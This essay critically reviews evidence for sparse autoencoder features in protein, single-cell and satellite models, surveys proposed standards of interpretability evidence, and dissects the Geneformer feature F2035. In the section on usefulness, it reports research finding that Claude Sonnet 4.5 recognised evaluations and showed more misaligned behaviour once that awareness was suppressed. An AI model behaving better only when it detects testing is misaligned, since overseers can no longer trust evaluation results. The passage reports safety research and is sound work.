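In *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025) tested features with very few labelled examples, the setting where features should have the best chance of success. They used six laboratory datasets measuring how well mutated versions of a protein work. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured function for randomly chosen mutants, averaged over the six datasets.

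| Labelled sequences | SAE features | ESM-2 activations | ESM-2 output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| 96 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 384 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

Across these and four harder tests, such as predicting mutations at positions absent from the training data, SAE features did better in 58% of cases. Their average advantage is small. With 24 sequences, green fluorescent protein alone accounts for two thirds of their lead over the activations. Without it, the averages are 0.42 for the features and 0.41 for the activations.

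Kantamneni and colleagues found no average gain from SAE probes on scarce text data. One possible reason Tsui and colleagues got a different result is that they trained a separate SAE on the relatives of each protein, so each one covered only the kind of variation that mattered for the task. Their features did badly wherever ESM-2 did badly.

The results on enzymes look stronger but lack the crucial comparison. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts 974 microbial enzymes into 161 classes by the reactions they catalyze, using an existing SAE for ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters.

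| Method | Right class |
|---|---|
| Presence of three-letter strings of amino acids | 57.3% |
| SAE features, on or off | 78.9% |
| BLASTp, which copies the class of the most similar known protein | 80.5% |
| SAE features, with their strengths added | 85.6% |

BLASTp found no similar protein for 12.6% of the enzymes, and these counted as errors. It got 92% of the rest right, so a biologist might do best to use BLASTp first and turn to the features when it finds nothing.

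Hu and colleagues also held out whole enzyme classes from training and tested whether the classifier could assign their members to the correct one of seven broad groups. It was right 47.7% of the time using the SAE features and 26.6% using the three-letter strings. This is good evidence that the features carry information beyond close resemblance to known enzymes. But Hu and colleagues did not train a probe on ESMC's own activations, so we can't tell how much the SAE contributed to the accuracy.

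The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, reported a feature for prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on its own set of genomes. The feature's signal was clean in some genomes and noisy in others. Its average score was 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier that used Evo 2. The gap is fairly small, given that the sparse autoencoder learned the feature without labels.

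### Predicting laboratory measurements

Probes learn from labelled measurements, so their success partly reflects the labels. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* avoids this problem by comparing features with laboratory tests that were not used to train or select them. It identifies features that match annotations such as "ATP binding site", then counts the positions at which a mutation silences one of them. Mutated proteins with higher counts had lost more function in the tests. This is better evidence about proteins than any match with a database. However, protein language models already predict the effects of mutations well, so the count may partly repeat information in ESM-2's ordinary output.

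A measurement can also influence a feature that nobody selected using that measurement. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* trains an SAE on a model already fine-tuned on the melting temperatures of nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The SAE did not use the temperatures in its training, but the paper acknowledges that the SAE's features are not independent of them.

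Protein design raises a similar problem, because researchers often score designs with another model. In *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns*, steering with SAE features raised the predicted activity of an enzyme. Tsui and colleagues also scored most of their designs with a neural network. For one small protein, though, another laboratory had already measured nearly every combination of changes at four positions, so Tsui's team could look up the measured values for its 50 designs.

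| How the designs were chosen | Average measured function | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with SAE features | 0.67 | 3.89 |
| Search guided by ESM-2 activations | 0.08 | 1.69 |
| Search guided by ESM-2 output scores | 0.15 | 1.69 |
| At random | 0.33 | 3.61 |

Steering with features did better than both searches, but so did random changes, which makes the searches weak baselines. Compared with random changes, steering doubled the average but barely improved the best design.

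### An atlas of two cell models

Biologists want to know which genes control which others, but this is hard to learn from models of cells because genes that are active together need not control one another. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, looked for signs of such control in Geneformer and scGPT, two models each trained on gene activity in about 30 million single cells. Both models process a cell roughly as a language model processes a sentence, with genes in place of words. Kendiukhov trained a separate TopK SAE on each layer, with 32 active features per gene.

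| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Dimensions per layer | 1,152 | 512 |
| Dictionary size per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Active features found, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Average explained variance | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Features with an annotation | 52.4% | 31.0% |

Kendiukhov annotated a feature if the 20 genes on which it was most active overlapped with a gene group in any of five databases more than chance would explain. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of features met this standard. For example, the top genes of one feature are all involved in cell division. Such groups are meaningful, but an SAE could find them simply because dividing cells use all of these genes at once. Running the same procedure on a Geneformer with shuffled weights would show how many annotations come from the data alone.

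Kendiukhov then ablated 50 well-annotated Geneformer features, one at a time. The typical ablation changed the model's output 2.36 times as much for genes in the annotated group as for other genes. (The highest ratio, 114.5, was for F2035, which the next section examines.) Part of this result follows from the test's design, because the annotation comes from the genes on which the feature is most active, and an ablation changes the activation only where the feature is active.

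In scGPT the typical ratio was 0.98, meaning no preference. However, the original gene activity levels had not been saved, and the test gave every gene the same level, so the failure is hard to interpret. A follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), notes another weakness in the earlier work on Geneformer's circuits, which traced only 30 features per layer, chosen from the best annotated.

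The most important test used data from other researchers' experiment, which turned down one gene at a time in a line of leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov picked 100 of these genes, including 48 for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. The TRRUST database lists known targets of each factor. If Geneformer had learned which genes a factor controls, turning down that factor should change features linked to its targets.

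Turning down a gene changed at least one feature in 92 of the 100 cases, so the features reflect the disturbance. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors (6%), below the study's 30% criterion for success.

Leukaemia cells might be too uniform for an SAE to learn the right features, so Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of these cells and immune, kidney and lung cells. At the best of the four layers tested, 5 of 48 factors showed the expected response, but none of the five was among the three that had shown it originally. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, luck alone would produce two or three passes among 48, so even the few successes may be false positives.

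Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer and not in the SAEs, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the features failed the test. The second round changed the cells used to train the SAEs but kept the same dictionary size, number of active features and incomplete list of targets. The test also used only 20 cells for each gene, and on average two or three features responded, which left few chances for a match. Running the same test directly on the measured gene activity would show how many of the 48 factors could have passed. Kendiukhov ran the gene-perturbation test only on Geneformer, so it provides little evidence about scGPT.

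Still, the result usefully limits what readers can infer from the atlas. A feature can reasonably suggest that some genes are active together, but it doesn't support the claim that one of them controls the others.

### Where the 70-fold compression comes from

Kendiukhov also presents the atlas as proof of massive superposition, because Geneformer represents 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70-fold. The arithmetic is

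$$\frac{82{,}525}{1{,}152} \approx 72 = 18 \times 4$$

The 18 is the number of layers, and the 4 is the ratio Kendiukhov chose before training between the size of each dictionary and the size of its layer. Each layer has its own 1,152 dimensions, so the ratio within a layer is just under 4. The same calculation for scGPT gives 12 × 4, or 48. Doubling the size of the dictionaries would have doubled both figures if few of the extra features were dead.

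The sum may include the same concept more than once, because a network can represent a concept in a different direction in each layer. Only 2–3% of features have a close match in the next layer, but that figure comes from comparing directions, so it doesn't show that the layers contain different concepts. Kendiukhov found that nearly all Geneformer features are strongly associated with some feature in another layer.

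The other headline figure is that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are invisible to SVD, a linear method closely related to PCA. A feature counted as visible if its direction had a cosine above 0.7 with one of the first 50 SVD axes. If each axis matched at most one feature, no more than 50 of a layer's 4,608 features (1.1%) could be visible, so a figure of about 99% was almost guaranteed. In the first layer, 41 features matched, close to one per axis.

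A layer with 1,152 dimensions has up to 1,152 axes, which together can express any direction exactly. So a feature that matches no single axis can still be a simple mixture of several, which a linear probe could find. The comparison shows that most features differ from the 50 main directions of variation, but it doesn't rule out detecting them with linear methods. Superposition may well exist in Geneformer, but neither figure measures it.

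### Forest types seen from space

False discoveries are especially easy to make with maps, because nearby places tend to be alike. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied AlphaEarth, a model that turns a year of satellite data into 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land. They trained SAEs with 1,024 features, about 16 of them active per square, and compared the features with existing maps of 20 kinds of land cover and similar concepts.

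A typical original number was related to 12 of the 20 concepts, while 88% of the features were related to at most one. But most of those features were related to none, and the share was 89% for an SAE with a frozen random decoder. Features that are rarely active are unlikely to match several broad concepts, whatever the SAE has learned, so the 88% is weak evidence that the features are cleaner. Training did improve reconstruction greatly, leaving 2.7% of the variance unexplained instead of 22%. The original numbers were still better for detecting a known concept, with an average AUC of 0.84 against 0.75 for the selected features.

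Three features seemed to divide woodland into tropical, dry and northern types. Of the 2,000 places where the "tropical" feature was most active, 80% had a rainforest climate. But when Benson and colleagues divided forest areas into random compact regions of the same size, these matched the climate and vegetation maps about as well, because any compact region is likely to fall mostly within one climate zone. They conclude that only field data could show whether the features separate kinds of vegetation or just parts of the world.

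### Hypotheses waiting for an experiment

Several of these studies end with a hypothesis that they don't test experimentally. Simon and Zou used one feature to propose binding sites in enzymes with none listed, and say that the sites still need validation. Adams and colleagues found that a feature for an ATP-binding site predicted which proteins hamster cells would fail to produce. They suggest that these proteins disturb the cell's energy supply, but ATP-binding proteins also differ from other proteins in many other ways.

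Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of uncharacterised proteins that may be enzymes. They found the groups by searching for keywords in the names of known protein domains, without using SAE features, so confirming one of them in the laboratory would not be evidence for the features.

The confirmations so far are narrower, because in each case the data already existed when the researchers made their claim. Where an experiment is impossible, as with forest types, the nearest substitute is new data from places not used to find the pattern. For a claim about disease, it would be data from a new group of patients.

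One feature from Adams and colleagues would be fairly easy to test. It helps predict that a protein will end up in a membrane, and it is active on runs of the amino acid alanine, for no known reason. A laboratory could alter the run in 20 such proteins and check whether they still reach the membrane. As a control, it should also alter an equally long stretch elsewhere in the same proteins. If 12 of the 20 proteins failed to reach the membrane after the first change and 11 after the second, most of the predictions would have been correct, but the feature would have contributed almost nothing.

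## Proposed standards of evidence, applied to one claim

An experiment like the one on runs of alanine could settle one claim about one feature. Several groups have proposed general standards for the evidence researchers should need before claiming that a feature, or any other part of a network, is what its name implies. These standards all require more than a convincing label, but some work that meets one would fail another. Other researchers would rather judge interpretability by whether it is useful.

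### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, set three requirements for a claim. It is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism again in new runs and on unfamiliar inputs. It is predictive if it lets them state in advance what the model will do under untested conditions.

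Their main example is a system that translates English into Spanish, where grammar forces it to give "the doctor" a gender. Suppose that in its training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, and that one neuron makes the system write the masculine "el doctor". The system is inferring gender from profession if the neuron represents "doctor", but not if it represents "male". Both labels fit every sentence like those in the training data, so telling them apart takes a different kind of sentence, such as one about a woman who is a doctor. The neuron should be active on that sentence only if it represents "doctor".

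Lee and colleagues rate SAEs "maybe" on falsifiability, "no" on reproducibility and "maybe" on prediction. None of the four kinds of method they rate meets all three requirements. Only concept bottleneck models get a clear "yes" on falsifiability. These networks have to reach their answers through concepts that experts have labelled. Because experts choose the concepts beforehand, the models can't find one that nobody had thought of, the task that seems to suit SAEs best.

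Lee and colleagues' "no" on reproducibility is about right for whole dictionaries, but part of their argument is mistaken. They cite Paulo and Belrose as evidence that features depend on the SAE's training data, but that study kept the data the same and changed only the random initialization. A better example in their paper is a feature for refusing requests, which other researchers found in chat conversations but which did not carry over to web text. A single rating for the method also doesn't distinguish features that reappear in nearly every run from those that don't. The three requirements are more useful for judging individual claims than for rating the whole method.

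### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a rule borrowed from economics. Economists who claim that one thing caused another normally state the assumptions under which their data would show it, so critics know what to attack. Lin and Liu want anyone who makes a causal claim about a network to do five things:

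1. State in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, report a test, work out how a violation would affect the result, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". Successful steering, for example, shows that a network responds to a feature's direction. It doesn't test the other assumptions behind the claim that the network itself uses that feature: that the dictionary has recovered the network's own directions, that the feature doesn't break down into smaller ones, that it has a single meaning, and that the dictionary hasn't missed other features that matter.

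Lin and Liu audited ten papers, and none had a section on assumptions. Five papers treated a good score as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim required, and three more did so with caveats. In a larger audit, between 19 and 26 of 30 papers did this, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between their two coders. Even the lower count includes all six papers on SAEs.

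The larger audit is weak evidence. The coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't know whether a paper's main text had a section on assumptions. Lin and Liu nevertheless treat the count of 0 out of 30 as their most robust result. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, compared with the roughly 42% expected by chance.

The smaller audit did cover main texts, but it classes the papers by Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues as making no explicit statement of assumptions. Both papers contain frank doubts about whether features reflect how a network works. The classification is defensible because these doubts aren't a list of assumptions that readers can check, but it makes the researchers look less careful than they were.

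Few published causal claims about SAE features would satisfy this rule as Lin and Liu wrote it. But it would be easy to comply with, since someone could do so by listing false assumptions. It also exempts anyone who claims only that a feature is active on certain inputs.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers specify the estimand, the quantity their method measures, and claim no more than that kind of quantity can support. The paper uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy: what goes together, what happens when somebody changes something, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one.

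### From an effect to a role

An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, illustrate this with zebra finches. A finch's singing broke down when researchers briefly silenced one region of its brain, but the song recovered when they destroyed the region permanently. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so the breakdown was poor evidence of what the region did. An SAE ablation resembles the brief silencing because the rest of the network has no chance to relearn.

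Hu, Jiang and colleagues ask researchers to keep returning to six questions:

- How much does the result depend on the way they measured it?
- Is a feature the right unit, or would a neuron or a larger group explain more?
- Does the network use the information?
- What operation does the component perform?
- How do the components depend on one another?
- What stays the same in other conditions and training runs?

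Most causal work on SAE features answers only the third question. Hu, Jiang and colleagues don't expect one study to answer all six, and they set no thresholds, so their scheme is better for finding gaps in the evidence than for rejecting a paper. They are stricter with claims about the outside world, which they too think need external validation.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi want to judge explanations as philosophers of science do. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they define the field as producing explanations that are about the network itself, refer to things really present in it, trace causes to effects and can be refuted. By this definition, a feature's label alone isn't an explanation, because it includes no causal steps. In a companion paper from 2025, they propose comparing explanations by their virtues, the qualities scientists value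 in a theory, such as simplicity. Virtues can help people choose between explanations that fit the data equally well, but they can also mislead. For example, sparsity, a kind of simplicity, can favour a single "blue square" feature over separate features for colour and shape.

The longest checklist comes from a website called Mechanistic Validity. Its overview, *The Five Validity Types*, adapts criteria from psychology, neuroscience, drug testing and other fields. The site's case study of SAE features gives them, as a class, the lowest verdicts on its scale. Neither page names an author, and the case study is out of date or mistaken in places. For example, it states that nobody has systematically measured how far features reappear across a whole dictionary, but Paulo and Belrose have done so. Still, two of its requirements deserve wider use. A "deception" feature should not activate on close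 relatives of deception, such as sarcasm and fiction, and ablating a different feature should not have the same effect as ablating that one.

### Usefulness as the test

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which ran the experiment on harmful requests, has moved away from standards of this sort. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks where success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to their real goal. For this team, that goal is making advanced AI go well. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, largely trying to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. It now thinks it learned far more from practical tasks, including those on which SAEs did badly.

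Their example of useful work is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in this model, but it was very good at recognising that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The experiment showed, without a full account of the network, that the original result was too favourable.

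Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved the same way. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team used to concentrate on a long-term effort to fully understand networks, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read the written reasoning may miss more problems.

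By this standard, SAEs would fail as detectors of known concepts but could pass as tools for finding surprises. Basic research with no measurable benefit would struggle to pass, although Nanda and colleagues leave room for exploration. One commenter on their post objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be good for. Leo Gao, who led the work on TopK SAEs, also prefers longer-term research. According to *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability*, Gao wants circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because deeper understanding should still hold when models change. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if every project has to beat simple baselines, the projects that survive may not be the ones that produce understanding.

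The more basic reply is that usefulness is not a reliable test of truth. A true feature may be useless because a baseline already has the same information, and a tool can work well for years with a false label. In the translation example, a tool that relies on the "doctor" label would work as well as one that relies on "male" until someone mentioned a female doctor.

Some of the most useful applications also depend on a true explanation. The 8% figure would be misleading if subtracting the direction simply made Claude behave worse, rather than mainly making it less aware of the test. To find out which happened, researchers have to steer the model equally strongly in other directions, which tests what the original direction represents. Lindsey's team also investigates incidents in which models did something harmful. Those investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the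 time, and a false answer would be worse than none. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

I think usefulness is a good way to decide which research to fund but a poor test of whether a claim is true. Many claims about features, including the one below, also aren't tied to any task.

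### The claim about F2035

When Kendiukhov ablated 50 features from layer 11 of Geneformer, F2035 had the highest ratio of effects on its own genes to effects on other genes, at 114.5. Its label, "negative regulation of cell differentiation", is a database term for genes that hold cells back from specialising. Like the atlas's other labels, it is based on overlap between the term's genes and the feature's top 20 genes. Annotated features at this layer matched nearly eight database terms each on average, so other labels might have fitted F2035 as well.

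Kendiukhov tested each feature in 200 cells and measured the effects in logits, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities. A feature's own genes are those in its annotated group, and the ratio is

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\text{average change, own genes}|}{|\text{average change, other genes}|}$$

Here are four of the ten features with the highest ratios, which Kendiukhov calculated before rounding the changes:

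| Feature | Own genes | Other genes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2035, cell differentiation | −0.208 | +0.002 | 114.5 |
| F3692, disposal of faulty proteins | −0.129 | −0.001 | 108.1 |
| F3933, signalling inside the cell | −0.196 | −0.004 | 55.7 |
| F1023, cell division | −2.799 | −0.367 | 7.6 |

The experiment is evidence that the model's output depends on F2035, at least in these cells. Removing the feature lowered the model's logits for genes in the annotated group by 0.208 on average, while the average for the other genes hardly changed. Lowering a single gene's logit by 0.208 cuts its odds by about 19%. This drop is too modest to support Kendiukhov's stronger claim that such features are "causally necessary".

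### Why the ratio is so large

F2035's ratio is high mainly because its denominator, the change in the other genes, is close to zero. The effect on its own genes was less than a tenth of F1023's. If the other genes had changed by 0.010 instead of 0.002, still a tiny amount, the ratio would have been about 21.

A small average doesn't mean that the other genes were unaffected, because increases and decreases cancel out. If half of them rose by 0.202 and half fell by 0.198, the average would be +0.002, as it was for F2035, even though a typical gene outside the group had changed about as much as a typical gene inside it. Averaging the absolute values of the changes would remove this problem.

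The averages across all 50 features show that cancellation happens. F1023's effect on other genes would by itself bring the overall average to −0.007, but Kendiukhov reports −0.005, so the other 49 features must have raised the scores of other genes on balance. Kendiukhov's summary that ablation affected a feature's own genes 23 times as much as other genes relies on that −0.005.

Selection adds to the problem, since F2035 stands out only as the most extreme of 50. We can estimate how extreme the winner should be with a crude model in which no feature is special. Assume that both averages vary from feature to feature along bell curves centred on zero, independently of each other, and that the curve for own genes is 2.36 times as wide. The typical ratio is then 2.36, as Kendiukhov found, and the chance that a feature's ratio exceeds $r$ is

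$$P(\text{ratio} > r) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{2.36}{r}\right)$$

| Result | Crude model | Kendiukhov's 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio above 2 | 55% | 60% |
| Ratio above 10 | 15% | 12% |
| Highest of 50 | Above 109 half the time | 114.5 |

A ratio of 114.5 is thus about what we should expect from the winner, even if F2035 is no more specific than the other features. F2035's effect on its own genes could still be real, but the model implies that the ratio would probably fall a long way if somebody repeated the test on new cells, because the near-zero average that made F2035 the winner would probably not recur.

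Kendiukhov gives no margin of error for the ratio. If the average for other genes had a standard error of 0.005, the data would be compatible with any ratio from about 18 upwards. The difference between the two averages would be a more stable measure. It is −0.21 for F2035 and −2.43 for F1023, so ranking features by difference would have put a different feature first.

### How F2035 fares and which tests are missing

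| Standard | F2035 in Kendiukhov's study |
|---|---|
| Falsifiable | Partly: the ablation could have failed, but the design favoured success |
| Reproducible | Not shown |
| Predictive | Not shown for any new condition |
| Discloses causal assumptions | No: the abstract reports "causal specificity", but the paper has no list of assumptions |
| Shows a role as well as an effect | No: the study doesn't test rival accounts of what the feature does |
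| Useful | The study reports no task that the feature improves |

The design favoured a positive result because a feature tends to be active on its annotated genes. A fairer test would compare annotated genes with other genes on which the feature is equally active. If both groups changed by the same amount, the label would add no information beyond the feature's activity.

Some genes' scores may also change easily no matter which feature is ablated. Researchers could check this with the 50 ablations if the changes for every gene are still available. They would make a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each annotated group, then check whether F2035 affects the differentiation genes more than the other 49 features do.

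The edit needs a control run that uses the SAE's unedited reconstruction. Kendiukhov passed only the edited reconstruction to the rest of the model, and even without the edit, the reconstruction misses about 18% of the variance at this layer.

Asiaee's method needs a score with fixed limits to give a margin of error, and a ratio has no such limits. Each cell could instead score 1 if the ablation changes the annotated genes more than it changes the equally active ones, and 0 if not. An average of one half over new cells would then mean no preference for the annotated genes.

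Reproducibility would take little work to check, because Kendiukhov also trained a second SAE on layer 11, using cells from several tissues, and has released the trained SAEs. Anyone can look for a counterpart of F2035 in that second SAE. Null comparisons with shuffled weights or partly random directions would also be worth running.

These checks would not test whether "negative" belongs in the label, because a feature active on every gene involved in differentiation, including those that promote it, could pass them all. If the label is right, the feature should respond more weakly to genes that promote differentiation, so those genes are the obvious near-miss cases to include.

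### Evidence for each claim of reality

F2035 could be real in any of the four senses that apply to features generally. The second column below lists requirements from published work, reworded for this feature. The third column is a synthesis, and its requirements don't come from the works named here.

| Claim | Demands from published work | Further demands (synthesis) | F2035 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
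| Input: the genes that activate it hold back differentiation | Silence on near misses (Mechanistic Validity) | Compare genes that hold back differentiation with genes that promote it | Top genes overlap with the database's list |
| Activation: the activations set these genes apart | The same feature in new runs and on other data (Lee and colleagues); a comparison with partly random dictionaries (Korznikov and colleagues) | Match it to a feature in the mixed-tissue SAE by the genes that activate it, as well as by direction | Not shown |
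| Computation: Geneformer uses it as the label implies | Stated assumptions, with a test of at least one (Lin and Liu); predictions that separate rival roles (Hu, Jiang and colleagues) | New cells, equally active control genes, and changes averaged without their signs | An effect on its own genes, of uncertain specificity |
| World: it tracks cells that are being held back | Evidence independent of the model (Hu, Jiang and colleagues) | Beat a simple average of the annotated genes' activity on new cells | Not shown |

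To test the claim about the world, researchers could use the kind of leukaemia cell on which Kendiukhov trained the SAE. Certain chemicals make these cells mature, and F2035 should become less active as they do. The simple average in the last row matters because the annotated genes might well become less active too. If they do, a biologist could follow the change without Geneformer or an SAE.

Researchers need to meet only the demands in the rows that bear on their claim. A biologist who wants F2035 only to suggest genes for an experiment can skip the two rows about the model, because the experiment will test the genes independently of the feature. Someone who claims that Geneformer itself represents a brake on differentiation needs both, and should start with the equally active control genes, since failing that comparison would undermine the claim however high the ratio was.
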